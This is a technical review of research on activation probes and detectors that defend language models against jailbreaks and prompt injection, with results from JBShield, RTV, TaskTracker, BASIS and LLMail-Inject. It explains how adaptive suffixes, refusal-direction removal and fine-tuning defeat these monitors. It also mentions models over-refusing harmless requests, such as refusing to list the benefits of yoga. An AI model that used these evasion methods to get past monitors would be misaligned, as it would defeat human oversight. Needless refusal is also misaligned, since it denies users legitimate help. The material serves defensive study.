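Circuit breakers push activations away from one fixed reference, the original model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) describes a method that instead pushes them away from whatever a probe currently classifies as harmful. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested it on two models that readily answered harmful requests: Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed, and an early Mistral-7B that had never learned to refuse.

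Many researchers regard this kind of training as risky, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique". A model that is trained to satisfy a probe may learn only to evade it. Developers would then lose a monitor without making the model safer.

At each step the model answers a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe gives every token of the answers a score $z$, which is positive if the token looks harmful. The training penalty is the average over tokens of

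$$\max(0,\ 1+z)$$

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. A second term penalises changes in how the model responds to ordinary instructions. After each update, the researchers refit the probe to the changed activations, using a fixed set of labelled answers.

Refitting the probe was essential. When the researchers kept it frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the model still gave harmful answers. The activations of harmful and harmless text had shifted together to the probe's safe side. They were still easy to tell apart, but the probe's original dividing line no longer separated them. When the researchers refitted the probe, the line rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, and the model's behaviour changed.

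The researchers scored answers to 40 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The last row is for a version with 16 probes, which can form curved boundaries.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Plain requests | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Standard, with refusals | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
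| Trained against a frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Trained against one updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trained against 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The prefilling results are the most informative. The standard model refused plain requests but often continued a harmful answer that the attacker had started, while the model trained against 16 probes rarely did. The GCG column is harder to interpret because the suffixes made the unprotected model's answers less harmful than plain requests did. On Mistral, training against 16 updated probes lowered all three scores from between 0.52 and 0.77 to 0.01.

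After training, the Llama model with 16 probes scored 62% on general knowledge (up from 61%), 56% on mathematics (up from 50%) and 51% on following instructions (down from 58%). The last two tests had only 100 questions each, so those changes could be due to chance. The researchers chose the training step with the least harmful answers among those that kept at least 95% of the model's average ability, so the overall loss was bound to be small.

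Both models rarely refused outright. They often reinterpreted a dangerous request as harmless, or gave an answer that looked compliant but had no usable content. Disrupted text was also common, especially from Mistral, much as with circuit breakers. The probe penalises harmful activations but provides no example of a good reply, so it does not specifically train the model to refuse clearly.

### Whether probes still work afterwards

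A probe fitted before training is of little use once training has moved the activations, but a new one works almost as well as the old one did. On Llama, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89 before training, and a new one had 0.90 after training against one probe and 0.87 after training against 16. On Mistral, the figures were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85. Probes could also still detect dishonesty in a parallel experiment, in which training made a third model more honest under pressure. These results are good evidence that such training need not hide harm from every simple probe.

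The evidence on security is weaker. None of the attacks took account of the probe training, so *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents the results as a proof of concept. Its tests also used single requests and don't show whether the models would resist the long conversations that defeated circuit breakers.

For models with public weights, the results were mixed. One common way to remove a model's refusals is to delete the direction in its activations that carries them. This raised the standard Llama's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the scores of models trained against updated probes by at most 0.07. But ordinary fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the model trained against 16 probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model scored 0.12 after the same training. A developer could therefore remove such a model's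 protection by accident while adapting it to a new task.

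## JBShield and its successors

If deleting one direction from a model's activations can stop the model from refusing, a defender might monitor that direction for signs of an attack. JBShield, a 2025 detector, monitors two such directions, and its designers reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke it on the same model, then built a replacement and attacked that too.

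### The refusal direction

An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and an activation's component along the arrow measures how far the point lies in that direction. To find the direction for a property, researchers run the model on examples with and without it and subtract one group's average activation from the other's.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is

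$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average activation. Suppose activations had two dimensions and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (4, 3), which has length 5. The component of the harmful average along $r$ is (5 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 5.2, and that of the harmless average is (1 × 4 − 1 × 3) / 5 = 0.2. The gap between the two always equals the length of $r$, so harmful instructions have the larger component on average.

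Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the component along $r$ throughout a model made it answer many harmful requests that it had refused before, while adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the exercise might be dangerous.

Very different models seem to share this direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens as Llama does. They rotated Llama's refusal direction to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations, then removed it from them. Harmful answers to plain requests rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, whereas removing a random direction resulted in a rate of 9.0%.

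The refusal direction is named for its effect on a model's behaviour, but Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent harm or danger. There may also be several such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that separates a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

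### JBShield's two scores

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar separation. They argued that the model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak request, but that the jailbreak adds something that makes it comply. They called these two parts the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. In Mistral-7B, the words most closely aligned with the toxic concept included "caution" and "warning", while those for the jailbreak concept included "sure" and "yes". The match was not always this clear, and for one of the nine attacks they studied, the closest words were mostly unrelated fragments.

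JBShield calibrates its detector against an attack using 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful prompts and 30 examples of the attack. The toxic direction $v_T$ is the single direction that best accounts for the differences between harmful and harmless prompts. The jailbreak direction $v_J$ does the same for the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. JBShield measures each direction at the layer where the two kinds of prompt used to find it differ most.

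For a new prompt, it takes the last token's activation at each of these layers, $h_T$ and $h_J$, and computes two cosine similarities:

$$s_T = \cos(h_T-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\ v_T), \qquad s_J = \cos(h_J-\bar h_{\text{harmful}},\ v_J)$$

The first score is high if the prompt differs from the average harmless prompt in the way that harmful prompts do. The second is high if it differs from the average harmful prompt in the way that jailbreaks do. JBShield flags the prompt only when both scores reach their thresholds. It then strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept in the model's activations, so that the model itself gives a safe answer.

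Requiring both scores to be high makes sense. A plain harmful request should have only the toxic score high, and the model will probably refuse it without help. Harmless role-play may have only the jailbreak score high, and the user deserves an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the second case with 850 jailbreak prompts whose harmful content they had replaced with harmless content. JBShield correctly let through at least 91% of them on three models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, where the toxic score usually stayed high.

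JBShield performed well against fixed attacks. Its detection accuracy averaged 0.95 across nine attacks and five models, on equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and the full defence cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks of their own. None succeeded on Llama-3-8B in 50 attempts each, though one reached an 18% success rate on Vicuna-7B.

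### Two ways out

An attacker can evade a rule that requires two high scores by lowering either one. Requiring both scores also lowers recall somewhat, even on attacks that aren't designed to evade the rule. If each score exceeded its threshold on 95% of attacks, and the misses were independent, the rule would catch only about 90%.

Derya and Sunar assumed an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector, including JBShield's directions and thresholds. An attack that ignored the detector succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly everything it produced. Their adapted attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings, and 53.4% in the best setting, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 0%.

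These rates count only the requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt, 88 to 96 of every 100. As a share of all requests, the average was about 43%. With JBShield's correction of the activations turned on, the success rate still reached 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not solve the problem either, and with 40 examples the success rate was even higher, at 64.1%.

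Across the five settings, the attack pushed the toxic score below its threshold on all but two of the 463 candidate prompts, but the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold on every one. A rule that flagged a prompt when *either* score was high would have caught them all. It would also have flagged harmless role-play, and an attacker who knew about it would have tried to lower both scores. That might have been harder, since Derya and Sunar noticed that lowering one score tended to raise the other. They chose to replace the whole detector rather than change the rule.

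### A fingerprint of 15 numbers

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), needs no examples of jailbreaks. It computes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activations for the last five tokens of the prompt at layers 18, 25 and 32. These 15 numbers form a fingerprint, and RTV measures how unusual it is compared with the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones.

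The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number normally varies and which numbers normally vary together. For a fingerprint $f$ and a group of examples with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Suppose a fingerprint had just two numbers, one from a middle layer and one from a late layer. Among harmless prompts, both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.8, so a prompt that is high at one layer is usually high at the other. One new prompt is 0.1 above average at both layers. Another is 0.1 above average at the middle layer and 0.1 below it at the late layer. In units of standard deviations, the deviations are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and for two numbers with correlation $\rho$ the formula becomes

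$$d = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The first prompt has a distance of √(0.4 / 0.36), or about 1.05, and the second has a distance of √(3.6 / 0.36), or about 3.16. The two prompts are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second combines values that rarely occur together.

RTV flags prompts that resemble neither the harmless group nor the harmful group. It computes a prompt's distance to each group and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. Plain harmful requests therefore pass, as they do with JBShield, and the model has to refuse them.

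### From an AUROC of 0.99 to false alarms

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts made by the attack that had beaten JBShield. It caught all 164 with a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, and 133 with a false positive rate of 1%. The test was static, since nobody had adapted the prompts to RTV.

A false positive rate of 5% would be very high for a public service. The measured rate was 7% on harmless prompts and 3% on plain harmful ones. Derya and Sunar used only 100 prompts of each kind, so the result at a 1% false positive rate depends on the scores of about two prompts.

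RTV was also tested on the nine attacks from the JBShield study, with 50 examples of each, and caught every example of five attacks. It did worse on GCG suffixes (88%) and on two attacks that produce readable prompts, AutoDAN (72%) and PAIR (58%). JBShield's accuracy on those three was 98%, 97% and 77%, but it had been given 30 examples of each attack in advance, and defenders usually can't count on knowing which attack they will face.

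### The informed attacker

Derya and Sunar next gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its fingerprints and threshold, and tested two attacks, each on 100 requests. The table compares them with the earlier attack.

| Attack | Defence | Success rate | Average search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to JBShield | JBShield | 53.4% | 40 |
| Adapted to JBShield | RTV | 0% | 40 |
| Adapted to RTV, first version | RTV | 4% | 526 |
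| Adapted to RTV, second version | RTV | 7% | 515 |

The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. Most of those steps went into failed attempts. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times the earlier figure, so an attacker who gave up early on difficult requests would use far fewer steps.

Readable prompts are probably a more serious threat than these suffixes. PAIR does not need the model's weights, and RTV missed 42% of PAIR's prompts even though they had not been adapted to evade RTV. The model might refuse some of the prompts that RTV missed, but an attacker who knew this weakness would have little reason to start with a suffix.

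### Does suppressing refusal look suspicious?

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict at layer 18 between the attacker's two aims. The attacker must move the activations away from refusal to get an answer, but must also make them look like those of a harmless prompt to evade RTV. Derya and Sunar argue that only a few requests allow both.

Their measurements do not fit this argument. They define the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues do, so harmful prompts should have the larger component along it. Yet they report positive similarities for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, so they seem to have measured along the reversed direction. If so, moving away from refusal means moving towards the harmless prompts, and the attacker's two aims would be compatible at that layer.

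Arditi and colleagues had found such agreement in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Harmful instructions had a strong component along the refusal direction. A random suffix left this component strong, but a working adversarial suffix reduced it to close to the level for harmless instructions. They tested only one suffix on one small model, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if there were a built-in conflict.

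RTV was still hard to evade in these tests. The informed attacks got the model to answer about 95% of the requests but seldom evaded the detector. At layer 18, the prompts adapted to JBShield had fingerprints between the two groups, but by layer 32 they had moved back towards the harmful one. *HARC* (2026) offers a possible reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model Derya and Sunar used, the directions for harmfulness and refusal differ most in the late layers. A suffix might therefore suppress the refusal while signs of harm remain and become visible in later layers. The attacker would then have to hide the harm at several layers and tokens, a different difficulty from the one Derya and Sunar describe.

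It is also unclear how much the extra layers help. With layer 18 alone, RTV caught 97.6% of the 164 prompts, and with five layers it did no better than with three. Those prompts were static, however, so the comparison does not test whether an informed attacker would find one layer easier to evade than three.

Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and the attack that produced the 7% figure. Zhang and colleagues had also tested their own defence against their own attack when they reported 0% for JBShield, and outsiders raised that to 46.2%. Derya and Sunar's printed formula for the attack does not match their description of it, so 7% is not a firm upper limit. They acknowledge that they tested only Llama-3-8B and that 7% is not zero.

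According to Derya and Sunar, Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can defeat many detectors that monitor activations, including ones based on Mahalanobis distance, with inputs that keep the activations looking harmless while the model still produces harmful output. Derya and Sunar reply that this work assumed an attacker who controls the input embeddings, and they leave such attacks on RTV to future research.

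### Harm-weighted pooling

JBShield reads one token and RTV reads five, but many probes score every token and then pool the scores. In September 2026 Bosco and Srinivasan reported how much the choice of pooling can matter. Their detector for Falcon-Mamba was a linear probe with mean pooling. When it flagged a prompt, the system pushed the model's activations along the refusal direction for the rest of the reply. This steering worked no better than returning a fixed refusal, so the protection depended on the probe.

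An attacker with white-box access found one suffix that worked across the test requests. The probe's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.00, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as with no defence. The suffix's own tokens scored so low that they lowered the average, and the median prompt score fell from 7.8 to −7.7. The scores of the tokens in the request did not change.

Harm-weighted pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher harm scores. If token $t$ has score $s_t$, the pooled score is

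$$s_{\text{pool}} = \sum_t w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_u e^{\tau s_u}}$$

When $\tau$ is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the pooled score is the mean. As $\tau$ grows, the pooled score approaches the maximum. Suppose a request has 10 tokens that each score 8, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens that each score −16. The mean is (80 − 320) / 30 = −8, so a probe that flags scores above zero misses the prompt. When $\tau$ is 1, each suffix token has less than a ten-billionth of the weight of a request token, and the pooled score is almost exactly 8.

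In the experiment, the suffix that had defeated mean pooling lowered the median harm-weighted score only from 46.0 to 45.7, and the detector flagged every prompt. Max pooling, which Google's probes for Gemini also use, did equally well. So did mean pooling once Bosco and Srinivasan set its threshold from harmless prompts. The original threshold had been too high, since harmless prompts scored around −24, far below the −7.7 of harmful prompts with the suffix.

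Even with a better threshold, averaging the token scores may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack, because each added token with a low enough score lowers the mean. Harm-weighted pooling largely prevents this. When the attacker optimised a new suffix directly against it, the detector again flagged every prompt, and the median score did not fall. A suffix cannot change the activations of the tokens before it, so the tokens in the request keep their high scores.

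That protection does not extend to changes in the request itself, which Bosco and Srinivasan did not test. They treat a changed request as a different one, but Karne's softened requests kept their intent while the model's internal reading of harm fell. Text placed before a request can also change how the model represents it, just as the long conversations that defeated circuit breakers changed how the model represented harmful answers.

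False alarms remain a problem too. An early version of the probe flagged 78% of harmless requests placed in a jailbreak template. Training on harmless requests in such templates reduced that to zero, but the probe still flagged 21% of a separate set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful.

The pooling experiments covered only Falcon-Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan tested Mistral-7B, a more conventional model, and found that suffixes adapted to the whole system raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. When they applied the push to every prompt, regardless of the detector's output, the rate was 2.3%, so the suffixes had worked by weakening the detector. But pushing every prompt made the model refuse 69% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 11% when it pushed only the prompts the detector flagged.

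## Prompt-injection probes beside a text detector

JBShield, RTV and the Falcon-Mamba probe all look for signs of harm or refusal, and a prompt injection may show neither. A planted line can have the same words as a legitimate request. The attack depends on whether the assistant starts to treat that line as its task. This happens inside the model, so activations are a natural place to look for it.

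Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compare this to a rule in some operating systems that a piece of memory may hold data or runnable code, but not both. By that standard, a model malfunctions whenever it follows an instruction from a document, even a harmless one. They call this malfunction task drift and built a detector for it, TaskTracker.

### Activations before and after a document

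TaskTracker takes two readings. It records the activation at the last token when the model has only the user's task, and again when the model has the task and the document. The detector uses the difference:

$$\Delta = h(\text{task and document}) - h(\text{task})$$

Suppose activations had two dimensions and the task alone gave (2, 1). Adding an ordinary document might move the activation to (2.5, 1.2), a difference of (0.5, 0.2). Adding a document with a planted instruction might move it to (2.4, 4.1), a difference of (0.4, 3.1). A linear probe could separate the two documents by the second number in the difference. Subtracting the task-only activation removes much of what is specific to the user's task, which the defender cannot know in advance.

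For both readings, Abdelnabi and colleagues added a request that the model list the tasks it was about to carry out, and recorded the activation before it could answer. This requires processing the text an extra time. On Mistral-7B, a probe without the added request still had an AUROC of up to 0.999, using activations the model computes anyway.

The training documents contained only harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, while the test documents contained jailbreaks, harmful requests and programming tasks. TaskTracker's probe on Phi-3 14B had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with two text detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields (0.988) and Meta's PromptGuard (0.974). The margin is small, and Prompt Shields did better on a harder private collection until the researchers retrained TaskTracker on similar data.

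In another test, the harmless documents contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but as part of the prose instead of as requests to the model. With Phi-3 3.8B, probes on two early layers had AUROCs of 0.618 and 0.577, not much better than guessing. Probes on three later layers scored between 0.989 and 0.997. The later layers evidently distinguish a question mentioned in a document from one addressed to the model, although the wording of the two also differed slightly.

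### An injection the model ignores

It is less clear whether TaskTracker detects that an instruction is present or that the model will obey it. Abdelnabi and colleagues had the model Mixtral summarise 1,000 chatbot conversations full of instructions it should have ignored. They used a version of TaskTracker that measures the change in activations as a distance. This distance averaged 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. For the conversations, it averaged 1.15 with a plain prompt, but 0.54 when the researchers firmly told the model in the prompt to ignore any instructions in them. This suggests that the activations reflect what the model treats as its task. Yet when the researchers sorted poisoned documents by whether the model had obeyed, the average distances were about the same.

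The distinction matters to users because, if the model would have ignored the planted line, blocking the email deprives the user of a summary and prevents no damage. Text detectors have trouble telling the two cases apart because the attacker's words are present in both. In *DriftNet* (2026), a simple detector based on surface features of the text flagged 17.0% of attacks that an agent had resisted, nearly twice its rate on harmless runs. It caught 90.2% of complete hijackings but only 11.1% of partial ones. DriftNet itself, which examines what the agent did after reading the planted text, caught at least 93% of each kind of hijacking.

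In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the two properties inside Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. They gave it the role of a customer-service assistant and tried to make it abandon that role. A probe on any layer, even the first, distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy.

To find the layers at which the model's obedience could still change, they took runs in which it obeyed the attack and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the average from runs in which it resisted. This had little effect on the answer up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it turned obedience into resistance in about 90% of runs. For prompts that worked only some of the time, the replacement raised the resistance rate from 57% to 93%. A random change of the same size lowered the rate to 15%, so disruption alone does not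 explain the increase.

Wen and colleagues think the decision builds up gradually in earlier layers and is easy to influence at layer 24. The replacement was much less effective on attacks with more varied wording. It changed the outcome in only 12% of cases on prompts from two public collections, though layer 24 was still the most effective place to intervene.

### The same difficult examples

If layer 24 carries information about obedience, a detector should also work well there. Wen and colleagues trained linear probes to separate attacks from harmless prompts, and tested them with 100 harmless questions written with the vocabulary of attacks. The layer-24 probe had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at the first layer and 0.892 at the last. When attackers replaced letters with similar-looking numbers, the first-layer probe detected 13.3% of attacks, while the layer-24 probe detected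 all of them.

They ran Protect AI's text detector on the same difficult examples, and its AUROC was 0.709.

The gap probably exaggerates the advantage of using activations, because Wen and colleagues trained the probe for their own customer-service setting but used the text detector as published. A text detector fine-tuned on the same prompts would have been a fairer comparison. The user was also the attacker, as in a jailbreak, and the attacks were in the user's message rather than in a document, so the results don't show whether the probe would find an instruction buried in a long email.

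### A suffix aimed at the probe

Wen and colleagues then gave an attacker white-box access to the model and the probe. The attacker optimised one suffix for use on many prompts, and it lowered the probe's score while the model kept obeying. Both detectors had thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC on difficult examples | Recall, plain attacks | Recall, same attacks with suffix |
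|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-24 probe | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| Protect AI's text detector | 0.709 | 0.625 | 0.600 |

The suffix more than halved the probe's recall but barely changed the text detector's, so the text detector went from being the weaker of the two to the stronger. All four recall figures are consistent with a test of 40 attacks. If so, the text detector caught only one fewer attack with the suffix than without it.

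This is a good argument for using both. A service that flags a prompt when either detector does would catch at least 60% of the attacks with the suffix, and about 79% if the two detectors' misses were independent (1 − 0.525 × 0.4). Wen and colleagues do not report how far the misses overlapped. But two detectors that each flag 5% of harmless prompts would together flag nearly 10% if their false alarms were independent, so the service would need stricter thresholds, which would lower recall.

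But nobody was trying to evade the text detector. Its steady recall shows that a suffix made for the probe does not transfer to it, but not what would happen if an attacker optimised against both at once. Protect AI's detector is public, so an attacker who had the probe could easily get the detector too. Nasr and colleagues usually beat that detector with adaptive injections, and they also got past combinations of guardrails, though none of these included a probe. An attacker would have to find text that lowers both scores and still controls the model. This may be harder than lowering either score alone, but Wen and colleagues did not measure how much harder. They recommend the probe as a complementary signal, not as a defence on its own.

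### People who had to beat every defence

The closest evidence comes from a public contest that Microsoft and others ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message. Participants knew how the defences worked and received feedback on each attempt, but could not see the assistant's replies.

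The table's first results column covers the hardest task, in which the email had to extract a confidential figure from GPT-4o-mini. The second column averages over all four tasks in the contest's first phase. The third comes from a later test on 25,323 emails that had made an assistant call its email tool.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success | Recall in the later test |
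|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8% |

Stacking the defences clearly helped, but one team in six still succeeded. The full stack also included the judge and a method of marking untrusted text, so its result doesn't measure how well a probe and a classifier work as a pair. In the later test, the classifier and the TaskTracker probe together caught 89.0% of the emails, close to the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent. However, these emails came from people facing many combinations of defences, and most had not needed to evade both detectors.

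In the later test, TaskTracker read the activations of Microsoft's open Phi models, even for emails aimed at GPT-4o-mini. In those cases it was a text-side defence, because it received only text and used another model's activations as features. Newer Phi models raised its recall from 76.1% to as much as 94.9%, so some of its advantage over the classifier may come from using a larger or better language model.

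The contest also gives some evidence that evading the defences conflicts with controlling the assistant. About 19% of the emails that the defences detected made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Some of the undetected emails were probably too weak to have worked anyway, so the conflict may be weaker than it appears from these figures.

In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were in place. The organisers had changed nearly every defence between the phases, so they could not tell which change was responsible.

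### Separate scores for presence and obedience

BASIS (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) is a defence that uses a separate probe for each of the two properties. It reads the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own set of weights, which sum to 1. Attention weights are internal states too, so BASIS is an activation-side defence even though it does not read the activation vectors.

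For each head, BASIS measures how the prompt's last token divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside data. If $I$ is the attention on the instructions and $D$ the attention on the data, the score is essentially

$$\rho = \frac{I}{I+D}$$

If an attention head puts 0.6 of its attention on the instructions, 0.2 on the data and the rest on formatting markers, its score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If a planted line then draws attention to the data and swaps the two weights, the score falls to 0.25.

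The presence probe is trained on clean and poisoned inputs, and the obedience probe only on poisoned ones. To label the inputs for the obedience probe, the researchers let the model answer and check whether it did what the attacker wanted. In use, both probes run before the model writes anything, and BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

On fixed attacks, the presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for all six models tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. PromptGuard averaged 0.921 and Protect AI's detector 0.950. The attacks used only six types of injection with three phrasings each, so they were probably easier to recognise than the emails in the contest.

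In tests by Qin and colleagues, the presence score was a poor predictor of which attacks the model would obey, with an AUROC of 0.707 compared with 0.953 for the obedience probe. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe relied on about ten attention heads and the obedience probe on 100 to 300, with little overlap. But a single probe trained on all inputs to predict obedience did nearly as well as the pair, with an AUROC of 0.949. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the model's behaviour, and using two probes added little.

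The practical gain was largest when the model could already resist attacks without help. Qin and colleagues had Qwen3-8B classify the sentiment of texts under six sets of developer instructions, with 500 attacks on each. The model resisted 322 attacks under the simplest instructions and all 500 under the two most protective sets. The presence probe alone would have blocked every resisted attack. BASIS blocked between 0% and 12.4% of them, depending on the instructions, and let through successful attacks in at most 3.8% of cases.

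Translation was harder. With Qwen3-32B, BASIS blocked 22% to 38% of the attacks the model would have resisted, and 6.2% to 18.8% of all attacks succeeded. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model told to reproduce a text faithfully is more likely to follow instructions inside it.

### White-box attacks on BASIS

Qin and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks that optimised injections against either probe, one using any text and the other only fluent text. These tests used Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 50 prompts for each adaptive attack and 500 for the fixed ones.

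| Attack | Probe it targeted | Success without BASIS | Success with BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Neither | 10% | 0.6% |
| Any text | Obedience | 90% | 24% |
| Fluent text | Obedience | 100% | 0% |
| Any text | Presence | 100% | 0% |
| Fluent text | Presence | 98% | 0% |

As with JBShield, an attacker can evade detection by lowering either score, but only the unrestricted attack on the obedience probe succeeded. The other attacks' failure in all 50 cases is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works 5% of the time would still fail in all 50 about one time in 13. The tests also covered only one model and one task.

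Text filters have the most trouble with fluent prompts, but BASIS stopped all of them in these tests. The attack that got through was free to use unnatural text, which a perplexity filter might flag, so the two defences could cover each other's weaknesses. Qin and colleagues did not test this combination, and an attacker who knew about the filter could look for text odd enough to beat the probe but natural enough to pass the filter.

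Obedience may also be harder to predict in agents, which take several steps before they do what an attacker wants. Wen and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on two agent benchmarks. A probe identified poisoned tool outputs perfectly from the first layer, but a probe for obedience had an AUROC of only 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on the other. Replacing the activation at a single token worked no better than a random change. The samples were small (62 and 24 cases), but Wen and colleagues conclude that an agent's decision forms over many generated tokens, so a probe that runs once, before the first token, may run too early to detect it.

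## Probes and text classifiers on unfamiliar data

A deployed detector receives prompts unlike its training examples, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Researchers usually test how well it handles unfamiliar prompts by holding some examples out of training. But if those examples come from the same collections as the training data, the detector can do well by recognising the collection. Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates the results of activation probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

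### Learning the source instead of the attack

Many public data sets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A detector can then classify a text correctly from any feature that reveals which data set it came from, such as its layout, length or a recurring phrase.

Suppose a developer has three data sets. The first holds office emails, all harmless. The second holds messages to a chatbot, half of them jailbreaks. The third holds emails with planted instructions, and because they come from one contest, all have the labels "Subject" and "Body". In an ordinary test, the developer trains on 80% of each data set and tests on the rest. The detector can learn that emails with those labels are attacks and other emails are harmless. It will then classify every email correctly without learning anything about planted instructions.

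In leave-one-data-set-out testing, the developer trains three detectors, each on two of the three data sets, and tests each one on the remaining set. If a detector is trained on the office emails and the chatbot messages, all the emails in its training data are harmless, so it may pass every planted instruction. If it is trained on the chatbot messages and the contest emails, all the emails in its training data are malicious, so it may flag all of the office's correspondence. A detector trained on the two sets of emails may rely only on the labels, which the chatbot messages lack, and so miss the jailbreaks. The developer pools the scores from the three rounds to estimate how well the method would work on new data.

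### How far the probes fell

Fomin combined 18 public data sets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The data sets covered jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. Fomin merged two that used the same password game, leaving 17 data sets, and ran 17 rounds. Eleven of the 17 data sets contained only attacks or only harmless text. The main probe was linear and read the activation at the last token of the user's message. The table gives its AUROC on four models.

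| Model | Ordinary test | Leave-one-data-set-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt would outscore a random attack rose from 0.4% on the ordinary test to 8.8% on unfamiliar data. The two Qwen probes did much worse than the others on unfamiliar data, and nothing in the ordinary test results indicated that they would.

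Performance fell far more on some data sets than the average suggests. A probe trained on part of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron wrongly flagged 0.8% of the remaining emails, which were all harmless. When the probe was trained on none of the collection, it flagged 17.4%. Results also varied between models. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

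Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling, because each data set's scores come from a different probe and the probes may not share a scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two data sets to 0.73 on another. This variation would also be a problem in practice, since an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the attacks.

### Shortcuts and failed remedies

The activations contain a lot of information about which data set a prompt came from, so the probe could have learned to use it. Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to identify each prompt's data set, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

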